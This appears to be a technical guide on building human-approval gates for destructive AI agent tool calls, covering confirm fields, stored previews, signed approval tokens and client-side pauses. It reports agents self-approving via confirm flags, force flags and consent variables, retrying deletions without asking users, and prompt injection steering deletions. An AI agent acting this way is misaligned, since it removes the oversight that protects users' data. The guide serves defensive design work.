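The server can't tell from the second call whether a person read the preview. When someone runs `terraform apply` without a saved plan, Terraform makes a new plan and prompts for approval. With a saved plan it doesn't prompt, even if the plan destroys resources, because, as HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains, it treats passing the file as the approval. This works when an engineer reads the plan before applying it, or when an automated pipeline holds the file until a reviewer has signed off. But an agent with a terminal can create a plan and apply it within a few seconds, and Terraform will make the changes even if no one has read the plan.

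With Neon's migration tools, much of the decision can depend on the model. In a walkthrough by Neon, a user asks Claude Code to add a column that records when each row was created. The agent prepares the migration, checks the temporary branch and asks whether to apply the change to the production branch. The user types "yeah do it" in the chat, and the agent calls `complete_database_migration`. Neon's server never receives the user's reply.

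The user in that exchange also sees less than the agent does. RNWY's *Neon*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, reproduces the tools' full descriptions, which instruct the model to ask for confirmation but leave the SQL (the database commands), data types, constraints and default values out of its summary. "I've added the `is_published` column" is easy to read, but it omits the value existing rows will get, which may determine whether old drafts appear on a public website.

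According to the same descriptions, the model has to pass the exact SQL back in the second call. This is because the server keeps no such details in memory between calls, so that Neon can run many copies of it at once, according to Glama's copy of the notes in Neon's code repository. The main branch therefore receives whatever SQL the model writes the second time, and the instruction to copy it exactly is only a line in a tool description. Neon recommends its MCP server for development and testing only, and tells users never to connect agents to production databases. The server also has a `run_sql` tool that can write to a database directly, so an agent with full access can skip the trial.

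## Accepting a confirm field only after a preview

An agent can skip or ignore a preview unless the server refuses to run any call it hasn't already previewed. After the preview, the model repeats the call with `confirm=true`. The broker E*TRADE uses a similar sequence for trades, with one call to preview an order and another to place it after a successful preview. But many confirm fields in agent tools aren't linked to a preview, which makes them much weaker.

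### The bare confirm field

openapi-mcp gives agents tools for calling web services. By default, it holds back every request that creates, updates or deletes something. Its *Safety Features* shows how to delete a service. The first call gives the service's identifier, and the reply is a confirmation request with the message "This action is irreversible. Proceed?" The second call repeats the identifier and adds `"__confirmed": true`, and the deletion goes ahead.

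The message doesn't include the service's name or list what would disappear with it. Nothing in the second call refers to the first, and the documentation doesn't mention any check that the first call happened. A model that already knows the field's name could therefore set it in its first call.

The documentation makes the agent responsible for asking the user to confirm. In its sample client, ordinary code asks the user and adds the field, which is better than leaving both steps to the model. But the sample passes on the model's arguments unchanged, so if the model has already written `"__confirmed": true`, the call goes to the server without the user being asked. Developers who copy this pattern should strip the field from the model's arguments.

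Command-line tools have the same weakness in their force flags. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, calls these flags "blank cheques", because an option like `--accept-data-loss` permits whatever data loss the command causes. When a warning stops an unattended run, the error message often includes the flag that overrides it, and an agent trying to make the command succeed will use that flag. Madden blames this for an agent dropping 87 tables from a production database. The article promotes a new version of Prisma, a database tool, whose `db update -y` accepts only the destructive operations in the current plan. That limits what one flag can permit, but Madden describes no check that anyone saw the list of operations first.

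An earlier version of Prisma, released in August 2025, detects several popular coding agents and stops them from running `prisma migrate reset --force`, which empties a database. The error message contains instructions for the agent to explain the danger to the user and pass the user's consent back in an environment variable, a named setting that a program reads when it starts. According to Prisma, the AI sets this variable itself once the user has agreed. In *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md*, Sundarani (2026) therefore recommends a written rule that the agent must show the prompt to the user and never approve it on its own. Without that rule, the error text is the only safeguard against an unapproved reset, because the agent can set the variable as easily as it can write `confirm=true`.

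### Checking the field against a stored preview

To make the field depend on a preview, the server has to remember which previews it has made. It can do this with a digest, a short value computed from some data that in practice changes whenever the data change. For `delete_accounts`, the procedure is:

1. The server checks that the caller may delete accounts and rejects any argument it doesn't recognise.
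2. It sets `confirm` aside, writes the remaining arguments in a standard form, and computes a digest of them together with the tool's name and the caller's identity.
3. If `confirm` is missing or false, the server carries out a dry run, stores the digest with the current time and returns the preview.
4. If `confirm` is true, the server looks for a matching digest that is recent enough, for example less than five minutes old. If there is one, the server removes it and deletes the accounts.
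5. If there is none, the server returns a new preview, explains why it didn't act, and stores the digest as in step 3.

In the running example, a series of calls might go like this:

| Time | Filter | `confirm` | What the server does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:30:00 | 365 days | Missing | Previews 14 accounts |
| 09:30:40 | 90 days | `true` | Finds no match and previews 212 accounts |
| 09:31:10 | 365 days | `true` | Finds a match and deletes the 14 accounts |
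| 09:31:15 | 365 days | `true` | Finds no record, because the last call used it up, and previews 0 accounts |
| 09:40:00 | 90 days | `true` | Finds only an expired preview and makes a new one, of 198 accounts |

With a bare confirm field, the second call would have deleted 212 accounts at once.

Step 2 uses a standard form because two calls can mean the same thing but differ as text. One may list its arguments in a different order, or write out a default that the other omits. If the server treats such calls as different, the only harm is an extra preview. A loose comparison is more dangerous because a server that ignores capitalization, for example, might accept the preview of one file as permission to delete another. The digest includes the caller's identity so that one employee's preview can't authorize another employee's deletion.

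In step 4, finding and removing the record must be a single database operation. Otherwise two identical calls that arrive together could both find the record and run.

Step 5 can also fail if the first call already has `confirm=true` and the server's reply, which contains the preview, gets lost. If the client automatically resends the request, it will match the stored digest, and the server will delete the accounts even though the preview never arrived. To prevent this, the server can store digests only for calls without `confirm`, or it can put an identifier in each preview and require it in the second call, so that the caller must at least have received the preview.

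A tool server for Supabase databases uses such an identifier and also stores the query. According to Glama's *confirm_destructive_operation*, the server rejects a high-risk query and returns an identifier in the error message. If the model sends the identifier back within five minutes, the server runs the stored query. Unlike with Neon's migration tools, the model can't change the query between the two calls. The server also requires `user_confirmation=true`, but this adds little protection because the model sets the value and the server checks only that it is true.

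If a company runs several copies of its server, they all need access to the same store of previews, because the second call may reach a different copy from the first. The server should also give its reason when it returns another preview, or the model may repeat a call that can't succeed. Bernstein, a system that sends approval cards to a chat client, records whether it refused a decision because the digest didn't match or because the decision came too late. It uses its own clock to decide what is late, even if the chat client still displays the buttons.

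### What a matching preview establishes

Compared with a bare field, the stored preview supplies several of the five facts behind an approval:

| Fact | Bare confirm field | Field checked against a preview |
|---|---|---|
| A preview was made | No | Yes |
| An entitled person decided | No | No |
| The decision covers this exact action | No | The arguments match the preview |
| The decision fits the current data | No | Only that the preview is recent |
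| Nobody has used the approval before | No | Yes, if the server removes the record |

The server can verify that it made a preview, but not that a person saw it, because the model can send `confirm=true` in its next step.

The mechanism is still useful for catching mistakes. sysdesign-wiki's *Destructive operation confirmation as agent guardrail* describes a simple form of it in gcx, a command-line tool that the monitoring company Grafana introduced in April 2026. The tool's catalogue marks destructive commands, and gcx refuses to run them without a confirmation flag. This takes very little work to build, and a reviewer can later find the flag in the agent's transcript. But according to the wiki, the agent is expected to look up which commands are destructive and include the flag from the start, in which case nothing interrupts it.

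A server that checks for an earlier preview does interrupt the agent, because a first call with the confirm field set only produces a preview. If the filter matches 14,000 accounts when the employee had talked about a handful, the model receives that number before it chooses its next step. This may well catch a mistyped filter or a connection to the wrong database, though how often models stop at this point is an open question. The check does much less against an attack, because if a web page has persuaded the model to delete customer accounts, a preview listing those accounts matches what the model is trying to do. An agent configured to confirm everything also defeats the check, as the wiki acknowledges about the flag in gcx.

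### A Discord server with an operator's switch

Developers can combine the confirm field with a setting that the model doesn't control. discord-mcp's *Confirmation* documents this combination for a tool server that lets agents manage communities on the chat service Discord. The requirement applies to about 70 tools, including those that send messages, delete channels and ban members. The server runs one of these tools only if the operator started the server with `MCP_DRY_RUN=false` and the call contains `__confirm: true`. If either condition isn't met, the server returns an error with a redacted copy of the call's arguments and a hint about what to add.

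The operator's setting, `MCP_DRY_RUN`, blocks real actions unless its value is exactly `false`. If the operator types `fasle` or `no`, the server keeps refusing them. Prisma's consent setting is also an environment variable, but the agent runs Prisma's command in its own terminal and can set the variable there. The Discord server's operator sets `MCP_DRY_RUN` at launch, and no tool call can change it. The operator keeps this control only if the agent can't restart the server from a terminal or reach the Discord credential.

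The operator sets the switch once for the whole server. After that, each call needs only `__confirm`, whether or not a preview came first. A ban is then protected only by a confirm argument, which the developers say is too weak on its own because a runaway agent could guess it. The agent doesn't have to guess, because the hint in the error message includes the argument. The preview also shows little, because the gate doesn't examine what a tool does and can only return the arguments it received. A gate like this on `delete_accounts` would show the filter but none of the 14 accounts.

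The gate also requires the same confirmation for adding an emoji reaction as for banning a member, so the model has to send `__confirm: true` routinely. It applies to tools that developers have marked `idempotent: false`, which is a risky criterion. Under MCP's definition, deleting a channel by its identifier is idempotent, because a second attempt has no further effect. A developer who marked a new deletion tool `idempotent: true` for that reason would accidentally remove its confirmation.

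The switch is most useful where the agent should never change anything, such as a test or a reporting job. If the operator leaves the server in its default state, no argument the model writes will make a gated tool act.

### Two designs for Katana's Confirm button

*ADR-0016* (2025) is a published record of a design decision for Katana MCP Server, an MCP server for Katana, which manufacturers use to track stock, purchases and production. In the early design, a call with `confirm=false` returned a preview, and one with `confirm=true` made the server ask the user through elicitation before it created anything. By May 2026 the developers had removed this step because Claude Desktop, ChatGPT and several other clients didn't support elicitation. They kept the two calls, which now use an argument named `preview`.

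The preview appeared in the chat as a card with Confirm and Cancel buttons. When the user pressed Confirm, the card sent the real call without involving the model. Katana MCP Server's *ADR-0015* (6 May 2026) lists what went wrong.

The most damaging fault was that the client silently dropped placeholders from the arguments of the card's call instead of filling them in. The server then created eight manufacturing orders with an empty `additional_info` field in a live system. The developers fixed this by writing the actual values into the button when they built the card. If the previewed arguments had included the field, a server that compared digests would have stopped the orders, because a call without the field wouldn't have matched.

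Other faults left people unsure what had happened. At first, pressing Confirm produced neither a notification nor a chat message, so the developers added both. The agent would show the card and also ask for confirmation in the chat, so users didn't know which one counted. When a call failed, the notification didn't include the reason, because the developers had written its text in advance. When a call succeeded, the agent often failed to detect this and described the preview again in its next turn. This could lead users to click Confirm again, which may create a duplicate order if the tool creates orders.

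The developers traced the last two faults to one cause. When the card made a call, the result went only to the card, so the model had no way to determine whether the order existed.

Their fix of 6 May routed confirmation back through the model. The Confirm button now posted a chat message with the tool's name, all the arguments and `preview=False`, and the model reissued the call as written. The model then received the result as it would for any other tool call, including the reason for any failure. They also added an instruction to the tool descriptions for the model to end its turn after a preview, so that users could confirm only on the card.

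This added 2 to 5 seconds and a few hundred tokens of text to each action. An order with 20 items produced a very long chat message, and the model had to copy all of it correctly. The developers had checked that models of the Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 class could do this, but one omitted field would have brought back the original fault.

Katana's developers considered storing the arguments on the server under a short identifier, but rejected this because the server would have to keep state and the model would need an extra tool to retrieve the arguments. The Supabase server avoids the extra tool by running the stored operation itself. If Katana had done the same, the model would not have had to copy the arguments, and the real call would have been certain to match the preview.

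Fifteen days later, Katana MCP Server's *ADR-0021* (2026) replaced the fix. MCP Apps, an extension to MCP for interactive cards, lets a card add information to the model's context for its next turn. The extension dates from 26 January 2026, more than three months before the first record concluded that MCP had no such feature and would not get one soon.

With MCP Apps, the button could call the tool directly again. The first click disables both buttons, which prevents a double order. The card then calls the tool with the arguments that the developers' code fixed when it built the card. It displays the result, or the reason if the call fails, and reports it to the model. If the user presses Cancel, the card locks and reports to the model that the user declined.

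The new design saves the 2 to 5 seconds, avoids the long chat messages, and no longer requires the model to copy any arguments. But it works fully only in clients that support MCP Apps. The developers believe that every client able to display the cards supports MCP Apps, and they name Claude Desktop, Claude.ai and Cowork.

The card can still fail to appear. Katana MCP Server's *Prefab UI* describes a live Claude Desktop session in which a stock-adjustment tool returned its result successfully, but the user saw no card. The developers had registered the tool as one that shows a card but hadn't connected a card to it. A server that stored digests would have counted this as a preview and accepted the next call with `confirm=true`.

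When the card does appear, whoever is at the screen decides whether to click Confirm. But neither of the May records describes the server checking that a click, or even a preview, came before a call with `preview=False`.

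## Issuing a separate, short-lived approval token

The model can't make up an approval token the way it can fill in a confirm field. What the token proves depends on when the agent gets it. Some products issue it only after a person has decided, while others send it with the preview.

### Building the token

Suppose that at 09:31:00 the administrator, Dana, approves the deletion of the 14 accounts, and an approval service issues a token that lasts 300 seconds. The service, which may be part of the server or a separate program, holds a secret key, K, that the agent can't read.

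1. The service writes the arguments in canonical form, another name for the standard form that lets a server match a call to its preview. It sorts the names and removes the spaces, which gives `{"filter":"no login for 365 days","never_logged_in":"exclude"}`.
2. It computes the digest of that text with SHA-256, a standard function that produces a 256-bit number.
3. It combines the digest with the approver, the agent, the tool, the expiry time and a nonce, which is a random number that the service uses only once. The result is the payload.
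4. It signs the payload with K and issues the payload and signature together as the token.

As a formula:

```
digest    = SHA-256( canonical(arguments) )
payload   = canonical(approver, agent, tool, digest, expiry, nonce)
signature = HMAC-SHA256( K, payload )
token     = payload + "." + signature
```

HMAC-SHA256 is a hash that needs a key. It runs SHA-256 twice and mixes the key in both times:

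```
HMAC-SHA256(K, m) = SHA-256( (K xor opad) || SHA-256( (K xor ipad) || m ) )
```

The function first extends K with zeros to 64 bytes. `opad` and `ipad` are two fixed 64-byte patterns, and `||` joins two pieces of data. Only someone who has K can recompute the signature or produce a valid one for a new payload. A single SHA-256 of the key followed by the payload would be weaker, because an attacker could append text to the payload and compute a matching signature without knowing K.

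Each field in the payload rules out a different misuse:

| Field | Value in the example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Argument digest | Digest of the text in step 1 | The agent uses the approval with a 90-day filter |
| Approver | Dana's login | The server can't check that an entitled person decided |
| Agent | The support team's agent | Another agent uses the approval |
| Tool | `delete_accounts` | A different tool that takes the same arguments accepts it |
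| Expiry | 09:36:00 | The agent uses the approval next month |
| Nonce | 128 random bits | The server can't tell a second use from a second approval |

Developers often get the canonical form wrong. *OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026), which proposes a token format, gives an example in which parameters are joined with `=` and `&`. One parameter `a` with the value `b&c=d` produces the text `a=b&c=d`, and so do two parameters, `a` with the value `b` and `c` with the value `d`. The two different actions then have the same digest, so an approval of one covers the other. The proposed format prevents this by putting a backslash before any `=` or `&` inside a name or value.

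The sample code in WorkOS's *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (2026), a tutorial from a company that sells login services, has a similar flaw. Its hashing function passes `JSON.stringify` a sorted list of the top-level argument names, which makes `JSON.stringify` drop any field, even a nested one, whose name isn't on the list. The tutorial's own tool takes a single identifier, which the function handles correctly. But if `delete_accounts` took `{"filter":{"inactive_days":365}}`, the function would hash `{"filter":{}}`, and an approval to delete accounts inactive for 365 days would also cover deleting those inactive for 90. The approval page would display the filter as `[object Object]`, so the approver wouldn't see the number of days either. Developers can avoid this by using a tested library for a published scheme such as the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS).

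### What the server checks

When the second call arrives with the token, the server goes through these steps and refuses the call if any of them fails:

1. It recomputes the signature from the payload and K, and compares it with the one in the token.
2. It checks that the token hasn't expired and that its lifetime isn't longer than the server allows.
3. It checks that the tool and the agent match. The agent's identity comes from its login, never from an argument.
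4. It checks that the approver may approve this kind of action.
5. It puts the arguments it is about to use in canonical form, hashes them and compares the result with the digest in the token.
6. It claims the nonce in a store that every copy of the server shares. If another call has already claimed it, the check fails.

The server deletes the accounts only after that. Step 5 has to start from the arguments the server will use. If the server copied the digest or the arguments from the token instead, it would be comparing the token with itself.

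Here is what happens to four calls, each made with the token from 09:31:00:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| At 09:31:20, with the filter changed to 90 days | The digests differ, so the server refuses. The token remains unused. |
| At 09:31:30, with the approved arguments | Every check passes, and the server deletes the 14 accounts. |
| At 09:31:35, the same call again | An earlier call has claimed the nonce, so the server refuses. |
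| At 09:36:01, 301 seconds after issue, with a token nobody has used | The token has expired, so the server refuses. |

If the agent edits the token itself, for example by moving the expiry to 10:00, the signature no longer matches and the first check fails. At exactly 300 seconds, when the token expires, Thallapelly's rule still accepts it but WorkOS's database query rejects it, so tests should use 299 and 301 seconds.

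Five minutes is a common default time limit, but the countdown can start at different points. In WorkOS's tutorial, it starts when the agent asks for approval, so if the user approves after four minutes, the agent has one minute left to act. In the example above, it starts when Dana approves. If work has to wait for an administrator, it is better to set two limits, perhaps a day to answer the request and then a few minutes to use the approval.

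### Making a token work only once

A signature can't show whether someone has already used a token, because the token is identical the second time. So the server has to remember the nonces it has accepted, but many companies run several copies of a server behind a load balancer, a program that spreads requests among them.

As with stored previews, looking up the nonce and marking it as used have to be a single operation, known as an atomic claim. Otherwise two copies could both accept the same token and pay an invoice twice. In a database, each copy can try to insert the nonce into a table that allows no duplicates:

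```sql
INSERT INTO used_tokens (nonce, expires_at)
VALUES (:nonce, :expires_at)
ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING;
```

The copy that inserts a row goes ahead. The other copy inserts nothing and refuses the call.

The atomic claim helps only if all copies of the server use the same table. Zscaler's MCP server falls back on an HMAC token for deletions when the client can't show a prompt to a person. The token covers the tool name, every parameter, an expiry time and a nonce, and lasts 300 seconds by default. But each copy of the server keeps its own signing key and its own list of used tokens in memory. If the load balancer sends the second call to a different copy, that copy rejects the token as if the parameters had changed. With four copies and random distribution, three out of four valid approvals would fail this way. Restarting a copy also invalidates its unused tokens. Zscaler therefore tells operators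 to run a single copy if any of their clients can't show prompts. It offers no setting to share the key because MCP's `requestState` already serves clients that can show them.

This design fails safely, because a copy that can't verify a token doesn't delete anything. Sharing only the key would be more dangerous, because all four copies would accept the signature but none would have a record of what the others had accepted. An agent could then use one approval four times.

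*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for power-grid control rooms that avoids both problems. It works on a digital twin (a computer model fed with measurements) of the Greek transmission network. Three of its nine tools need an operator's approval: one that simulates a line failure and two that start forecasts. The approval token covers the user, the session, the tool and the checked arguments. All the server's worker processes share one cache, and a worker must atomically claim the token there before it acts. If the same token is used twice at the same moment, the second use fails, whichever worker receives it.

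The shared store also has to survive a restart, unless losing it is harmless. If the store lists used tokens and is empty after a restart, every used token that hasn't expired will work again. Zscaler avoids this because a restart destroys the key as well as the list. A store of open approvals, like the table in WorkOS's tutorial, is also safe to lose, because the server refuses any approval it can't find. Chio, a code library that checks agents' tool calls, is meant to record used tokens in a database that survives a restart. It keeps each record for an hour and refuses any token that lasts longer than that, because the token could outlast its record.

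In Thallapelly's design, the server records the nonce only after every other check has passed. Otherwise, an attacker who intercepts a token could change one character and submit the damaged copy. The signature check would fail, but the server would already have recorded the nonce, so it would refuse the real token as a repeat.

The server should claim the nonce before it starts the action. If it claimed the nonce afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave the token usable again. The drawback is that a failed action still uses up the approval. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, explicitly adopts this rule, so a permit allows one attempt, which counts even if the tool fails.

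### When the agent asks for a fresh token

Single-use tokens don't prevent every repeated call. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with permission to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost, so the agent treats the call as failed and requests it again. If the issuer records only that the first token was used, it may issue a second one for the same approval, and the money is then sent twice even though each token was used only once.

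Xu and colleagues tested how agents react to uncertain results like this one. They ran models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, three times each, for 10,152 runs in total. The agents often followed a call with another that meant the same thing. Tokens didn't stop these repeats when the issuer tracked each token only by its own identifier.

The researchers' remedy, CapLease, attaches the limit to the approval rather than to the token. It works in four steps:

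1. When a person confirms an action, the system creates one record for that pair of action and confirmation. The database allows no second record for the same pair, so a repeated request gets the existing one.
2. Before acting, the system moves the record from "issued" to "prepared" in one atomic step. Only one caller can succeed.
3. It sends the call to the outside service with an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same on every retry. CapLease computes it by hashing the record's number, the number of the permitted use and the tool's name.
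4. When the service returns a receipt with the same key, the system marks the record as "committed".

If the reply gets lost, the record stays in "prepared", and the retry carries the same key. A bank that recognises the key returns the earlier result without sending the money again. If the bank ignores such keys, CapLease can still guarantee that it admitted the approval only once, but the bank might send the money more than once.

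The researchers also built a version that keeps the whole record on the server and gives the agent's side only a reference to it. This version protected against repeats equally well, which suggests that a small team with one central server can get most of the benefit from a well-designed database table, without a signed token.

CapLease relies on each decision having one stable identifier. If the agent's retry opens a new approval request and Dana approves it, the system treats this as a second decision and pays again. The approval screen for payments should therefore show a warning when an identical request is still unresolved.

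### Who holds the key

Anyone who can read K can issue approvals, so K needs the same confinement as the database password.

Some products don't use a secret key. ai-tool-guard's *Approval Workflows* describes a "signed token", but the documented fields contain only an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the tool's name and arguments, which anyone who knows them can compute. This does little harm in ai-tool-guard, because the token stays in one program's memory and the developer's approval function returns the decision directly. But a developer who sent the token to another service and later accepted it as proof of approval would have no protection against forgery.

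The library also lets the approver change the arguments, for example by narrowing a deletion of all records to test records. This is useful, but the library computes the hash before the change, so the hash doesn't match the call that runs. A system that allows edits should compute the hash from the final arguments.

With HMAC, any component that can check a token can also create one. If the approval service and the tool server are separate programs, both need K, and an attacker who breaks into either can approve anything. A public-key signature avoids this. The approver signs the token with a private key, and the server checks it with the matching public key, which can't create signatures.

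Chio works this way. Each request lists the public keys of the people who may approve it, and Chio refuses the token if the list is empty or the signer isn't on it. The digest covers the server's name as well as the tool and its arguments, so an approval for a test server won't work on the production server. The signed token also includes the decision. If the accompanying web request contains "approved" but the token contains "denied", Chio rejects it before changing any record.

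The drawback is that every approver needs a key, a safe place to keep it and a way to replace it. The company also has to remove the keys of people who leave. HMAC is usually enough for a single server that issues and checks its own tokens.

### A token sent to the agent with the preview

None of this cryptography shows that a person made a decision. In Zscaler's fallback, the agent calls a delete tool and the server returns a token and a warning that names the operation and the target. The agent is supposed to show the user the warning, wait for approval and call the tool again with the token, but it already has everything it needs to make the second call without asking the user.

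Zscaler's documentation now warns that an agent tricked by an attacker into deleting something also receives the token and can use it in the same turn. The token prevents anyone from changing the target, reusing the approval or forging one between the proposal and the action, but it doesn't show that a person approved anything in that interval.

Earlier versions of Zscaler's documentation made stronger claims for the token. One presented it as a replacement for `confirmed=true` that prevents prompt-injection attacks, in which text planted by an attacker steers the model. Another explained that an attacker can't compute the signature. That is true, but the attacker doesn't need to compute it, because the server gives the agent a valid token.

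Zscaler's *Release Notes* (2026) withdrew the claim in version 0.15.0 on July 30. They also report that agents skipped user approval even without an attack. On clients that can't show prompts, including one way of connecting Claude Desktop, the server's message read like an instruction to retry, and agents retried the deletion in the same turn without asking the user. The new message tells the agent to get an explicit yes from the user first. This should reduce accidents, but the model may still ignore the instruction.

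The same release fixed a second fault. The documentation described the tokens as single-use, but the server accepted a valid token repeatedly for its full five minutes, so one approval could authorise several deletions. This is a good reason to test whether a token can be replayed, even if it is documented as single-use.

Zscaler documents how to use the token with no person involved. In a few lines of code, an automated pipeline that has to delete something can call the tool, read the token from the result and call again with it. That is reasonable if someone approved the pipeline's work earlier, but the server can't distinguish such a pipeline from an agent whose user approved the deletion, or from an agent that never asked its user.

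This kind of token therefore establishes about as much as a confirm field checked against a stored preview. The stored preview is simpler to build if the server already has a database. The signed token suits a server that can't store each preview, although the server still needs somewhere to record the tokens it has accepted.

### An approval given in a separate channel

For the token to be evidence of a decision, it must become valid only when a person acts somewhere the agent can't. WorkOS's tutorial does this in a web browser, using a tool that deletes a company's software environment and all its data:

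1. The agent calls `delete_environment`. The server stores a pending approval with the user's identity, the tool, the arguments and their digest, and returns a link.
2. The agent asks the user to open the link. The web page requires a fresh login, which the tutorial calls step-up authentication. For this tool the user has to log in again every time. For replacing access keys, a login within the last two minutes is enough.
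3. The page shows the action and its arguments, and the user clicks Approve. The web application checks the login's age again at this point, because the user may have left the page open over lunch. It then marks the approval as granted and stores the time of the login.
4. The agent calls the tool again with the approval's identifier. The server makes one atomic update, which succeeds only if the approval belongs to this user, names this tool, has the same argument digest, has the status "approved" and hasn't expired. The update marks the approval as consumed.

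The agent has the identifier from the start, and the server doesn't sign it. The identifier has no effect until the status changes, and only the web application changes the status. WorkOS's approval is therefore much better evidence of a decision than Zscaler's signed token, and it uses simpler cryptography.

An agent that controls the user's browser could open the link and click Approve itself. Requiring a fresh login stops it only if the login needs something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint or a code from a phone, rather than just a password saved in the browser.

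In the tutorial, users approve their own agents' requests, which works for someone deleting their own environment. In the running example, the employee has no authority over customer accounts, so the link would have to go to Dana, and the server would have to store the requester and the approver separately. The approval page also shows only the call's arguments, so for `delete_accounts`, developers should add the dry run's list of 14 accounts.

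WorkOS suggests testing that the server refuses an approval that has expired, has already been used, was issued for a different environment, or is presented by another user's agent. Developers should also test what happens when a user clicks to approve the same request twice. The tutorial's approve function checks that the approval is pending and then marks it as approved in a separate step. Two clicks could therefore both pass the check, and the slower request could mark the approval as approved again after the agent has used it, which would allow another deletion. The change to "approved" should also be atomic and succeed only from "pending".

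RFC 9470 already defines a way for servers to require a fresh login. The server rejects the call with an error specifying how recent the login must be, and the client sends the user to log in again. WorkOS reports that very few MCP clients handle this error mid-session. The others pass it to the model as a general failure, and the model tries something else. WorkOS also doesn't document the setting for login recency on its own login endpoint for MCP clients. The browser link, by contrast, works with any client that can display text.

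In its first reply, WorkOS tells the model not to retry automatically, because some models would otherwise repeat the call until they ran out of turns. A vague error could also lead the model to try a similar tool that the developers forgot to protect.

The control-room assistant separates approval from the model even further. The server suspends the action and sends the token to the operator's dashboard, which displays an approval prompt. The operator has to act on that prompt, and typing "yes" in the chat doesn't count. The dashboard then sends the token to a separate address, `/approve/`, which the model can't call because it can only propose one of the listed tools or give a final answer.

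Mylonas and colleagues tested the assistant with four language models on 118 tasks, three times each. In all 1,416 runs, no action that needed approval ran without it. When they removed the layer that enforces the rules, one of the models carried out the action in all 45 runs that required approval. The layer's checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request in total.

This is strong evidence that the protection came from the surrounding code and not from the model's caution. The evidence on replay is weaker, because only one of the 118 tasks (12 runs) involves a used token. The approved actions only start simulations and forecasts, so the study doesn't test approvals for switching real equipment. The study also doesn't measure how carefully operators read the prompts.

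### Two proposals from 2026

Each of these systems has its own token format. Two internet drafts from August 2026 propose common rules, but they are individual proposals, not standards. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and a draft expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Thallapelly's draft expires on 16 February 2027 and the other on 28 February.

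Thallapelly wants the token to prove what the approver's screen displayed. The approver's phone or computer keeps a private key in secure hardware. The device shows the action, gets the approver's consent and signs a digest of the action and a digest of the displayed text. The server recomputes both digests from the action it is about to run.

The second digest addresses the problem that a token can exactly cover an action whose details the approver never saw. Until July 2026, Zscaler's warning gave the target of many deletions as "unknown", and it still does for two tools that delete lists of web addresses. Thallapelly's draft includes a test case in which the action's digest is correct but the approver saw different text, and the server must refuse.

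The draft acknowledges that the signature doesn't prove that anyone read or understood the text, and that a fully compromised phone could falsely report that it is in good condition. The displayed text contains only the action's name and parameters, so Dana would see the 14 accounts only if the agent passed their numbers as parameters. The token shows what the approver agreed to, but not whether the facts are still true when the action runs.

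*tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026) puts the check in the client instead. Before passing on a call from a Claude or ChatGPT model, or any call to an MCP server, the client writes the arguments in JCS form, hashes them with SHA-256 and looks for a permission with the same digest. If the digests differ, or the permission is missing, expired or used, the client returns an error to the model. Otherwise it uses up the permission and then makes the call.

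Under the draft, each call needs its own permission even when a model makes several at once, so approval of a search doesn't cover a payment made alongside it. The client must wait until the model has finished writing a call before checking it. The permission also names the server, so a different server can't use that permission by offering a tool with the same name.

Checking permissions in the client avoids changes to the tool servers, but a program that bypasses the client also bypasses the check. Under Das's rules, an automatic policy can grant permission for routine calls, so a valid permission doesn't by itself show that a person approved the call. Das estimates the added delay at less than a millisecond to a few milliseconds, and a typical model call at 200 to 2,000 milliseconds. The control-room measurements also suggest that the delay is small.

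Both drafts compare recorded details of a call, so they miss side effects that leave those details unchanged. A stronger signature or a shorter time limit doesn't fix this. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, replayed 118 coding-agent runs and found that a token bound to recorded fields stopped agent and session mismatches but not these side effects.

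## Collecting the decision in the client

An approval token needs a separate service or web page where the approver decides. Many clients can collect the decision themselves, because a user is usually at the screen. The client holds the call, prompts the user, attaches an approval tag to the call's identifier and resumes the run.

### Pausing and resuming a run

In Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building agents, developers write approval rules for their tools. A rule can depend on the arguments. In an example from AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, administrators can pay up to $1,000 without a prompt, larger payments wait for a person, and the library refuses payments requested by anyone else. If the rule for `delete_accounts` requires approval, a call goes like this:

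1. The model writes the call.
2. The library doesn't run the tool. It returns a `tool-approval-request` with an `approvalId`, and the run stops.
3. The application asks the user and adds the answer to the message history:

```json
{
  "type": "tool-approval-response",
  "approvalId": "approval-71",
  "approved": true,
  "reason": "Checked all 14 accounts"
}
```

4. The application calls the agent again with the longer history. If the user approved, the library runs the tool. If not, the model receives the refusal.

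Application code writes the response, so the model can't approve its own call by adding an argument, as it can with a confirm field.

Mistral's interface keeps the held call on the company's own servers. As Mistral's *Human-in-the-loop* shows, the application receives the call marked as pending:

```json
{
  "type": "function.call",
  "tool_call_id": "call-71",
  "name": "delete_accounts",
  "arguments": "{\"filter\": \"no login for 365 days\"}",
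  "confirmation_status": "pending"
}
```

To approve it, the application sends this to the same conversation:

```json
{
  "tool_confirmations": [
    { "tool_call_id": "call-71", "confirmation": "allow" }
  ]
}
```

The reply contains no arguments, so nobody can change the filter between the prompt and the deletion. With the AI SDK, the application sends back the whole history, including the tool call and its filter.

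OpenAI's Agents SDK returns calls awaiting approval in a list named `interruptions`, along with the state of the run. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the application can store this state and resume the run much later. The state includes any decisions already made, and the guide's sample code writes it to `result.json`. An agent with file tools might be able to edit that file and approve its own call, so developers should keep the state where the agent can't reach it.

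One approval can also cover more than one action. With OpenAI's `alwaysApprove` option, approving one `delete_accounts` call also approves every later call to that tool in the run, whatever filter those calls use. When an agent operates a computer's screen, one call awaiting approval may contain several actions, such as moving the pointer and then clicking.

Developers should also check which tools the pause applies to. The AI SDK doesn't pause for tools that the model provider runs, and it doesn't support approval rules for the tools of a subagent (an agent called by another agent). A developer who gives `delete_accounts` to a subagent therefore needs another safeguard. OpenAI's library does pause for subagents' tool calls.

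### Refusing with a reason and editing the call

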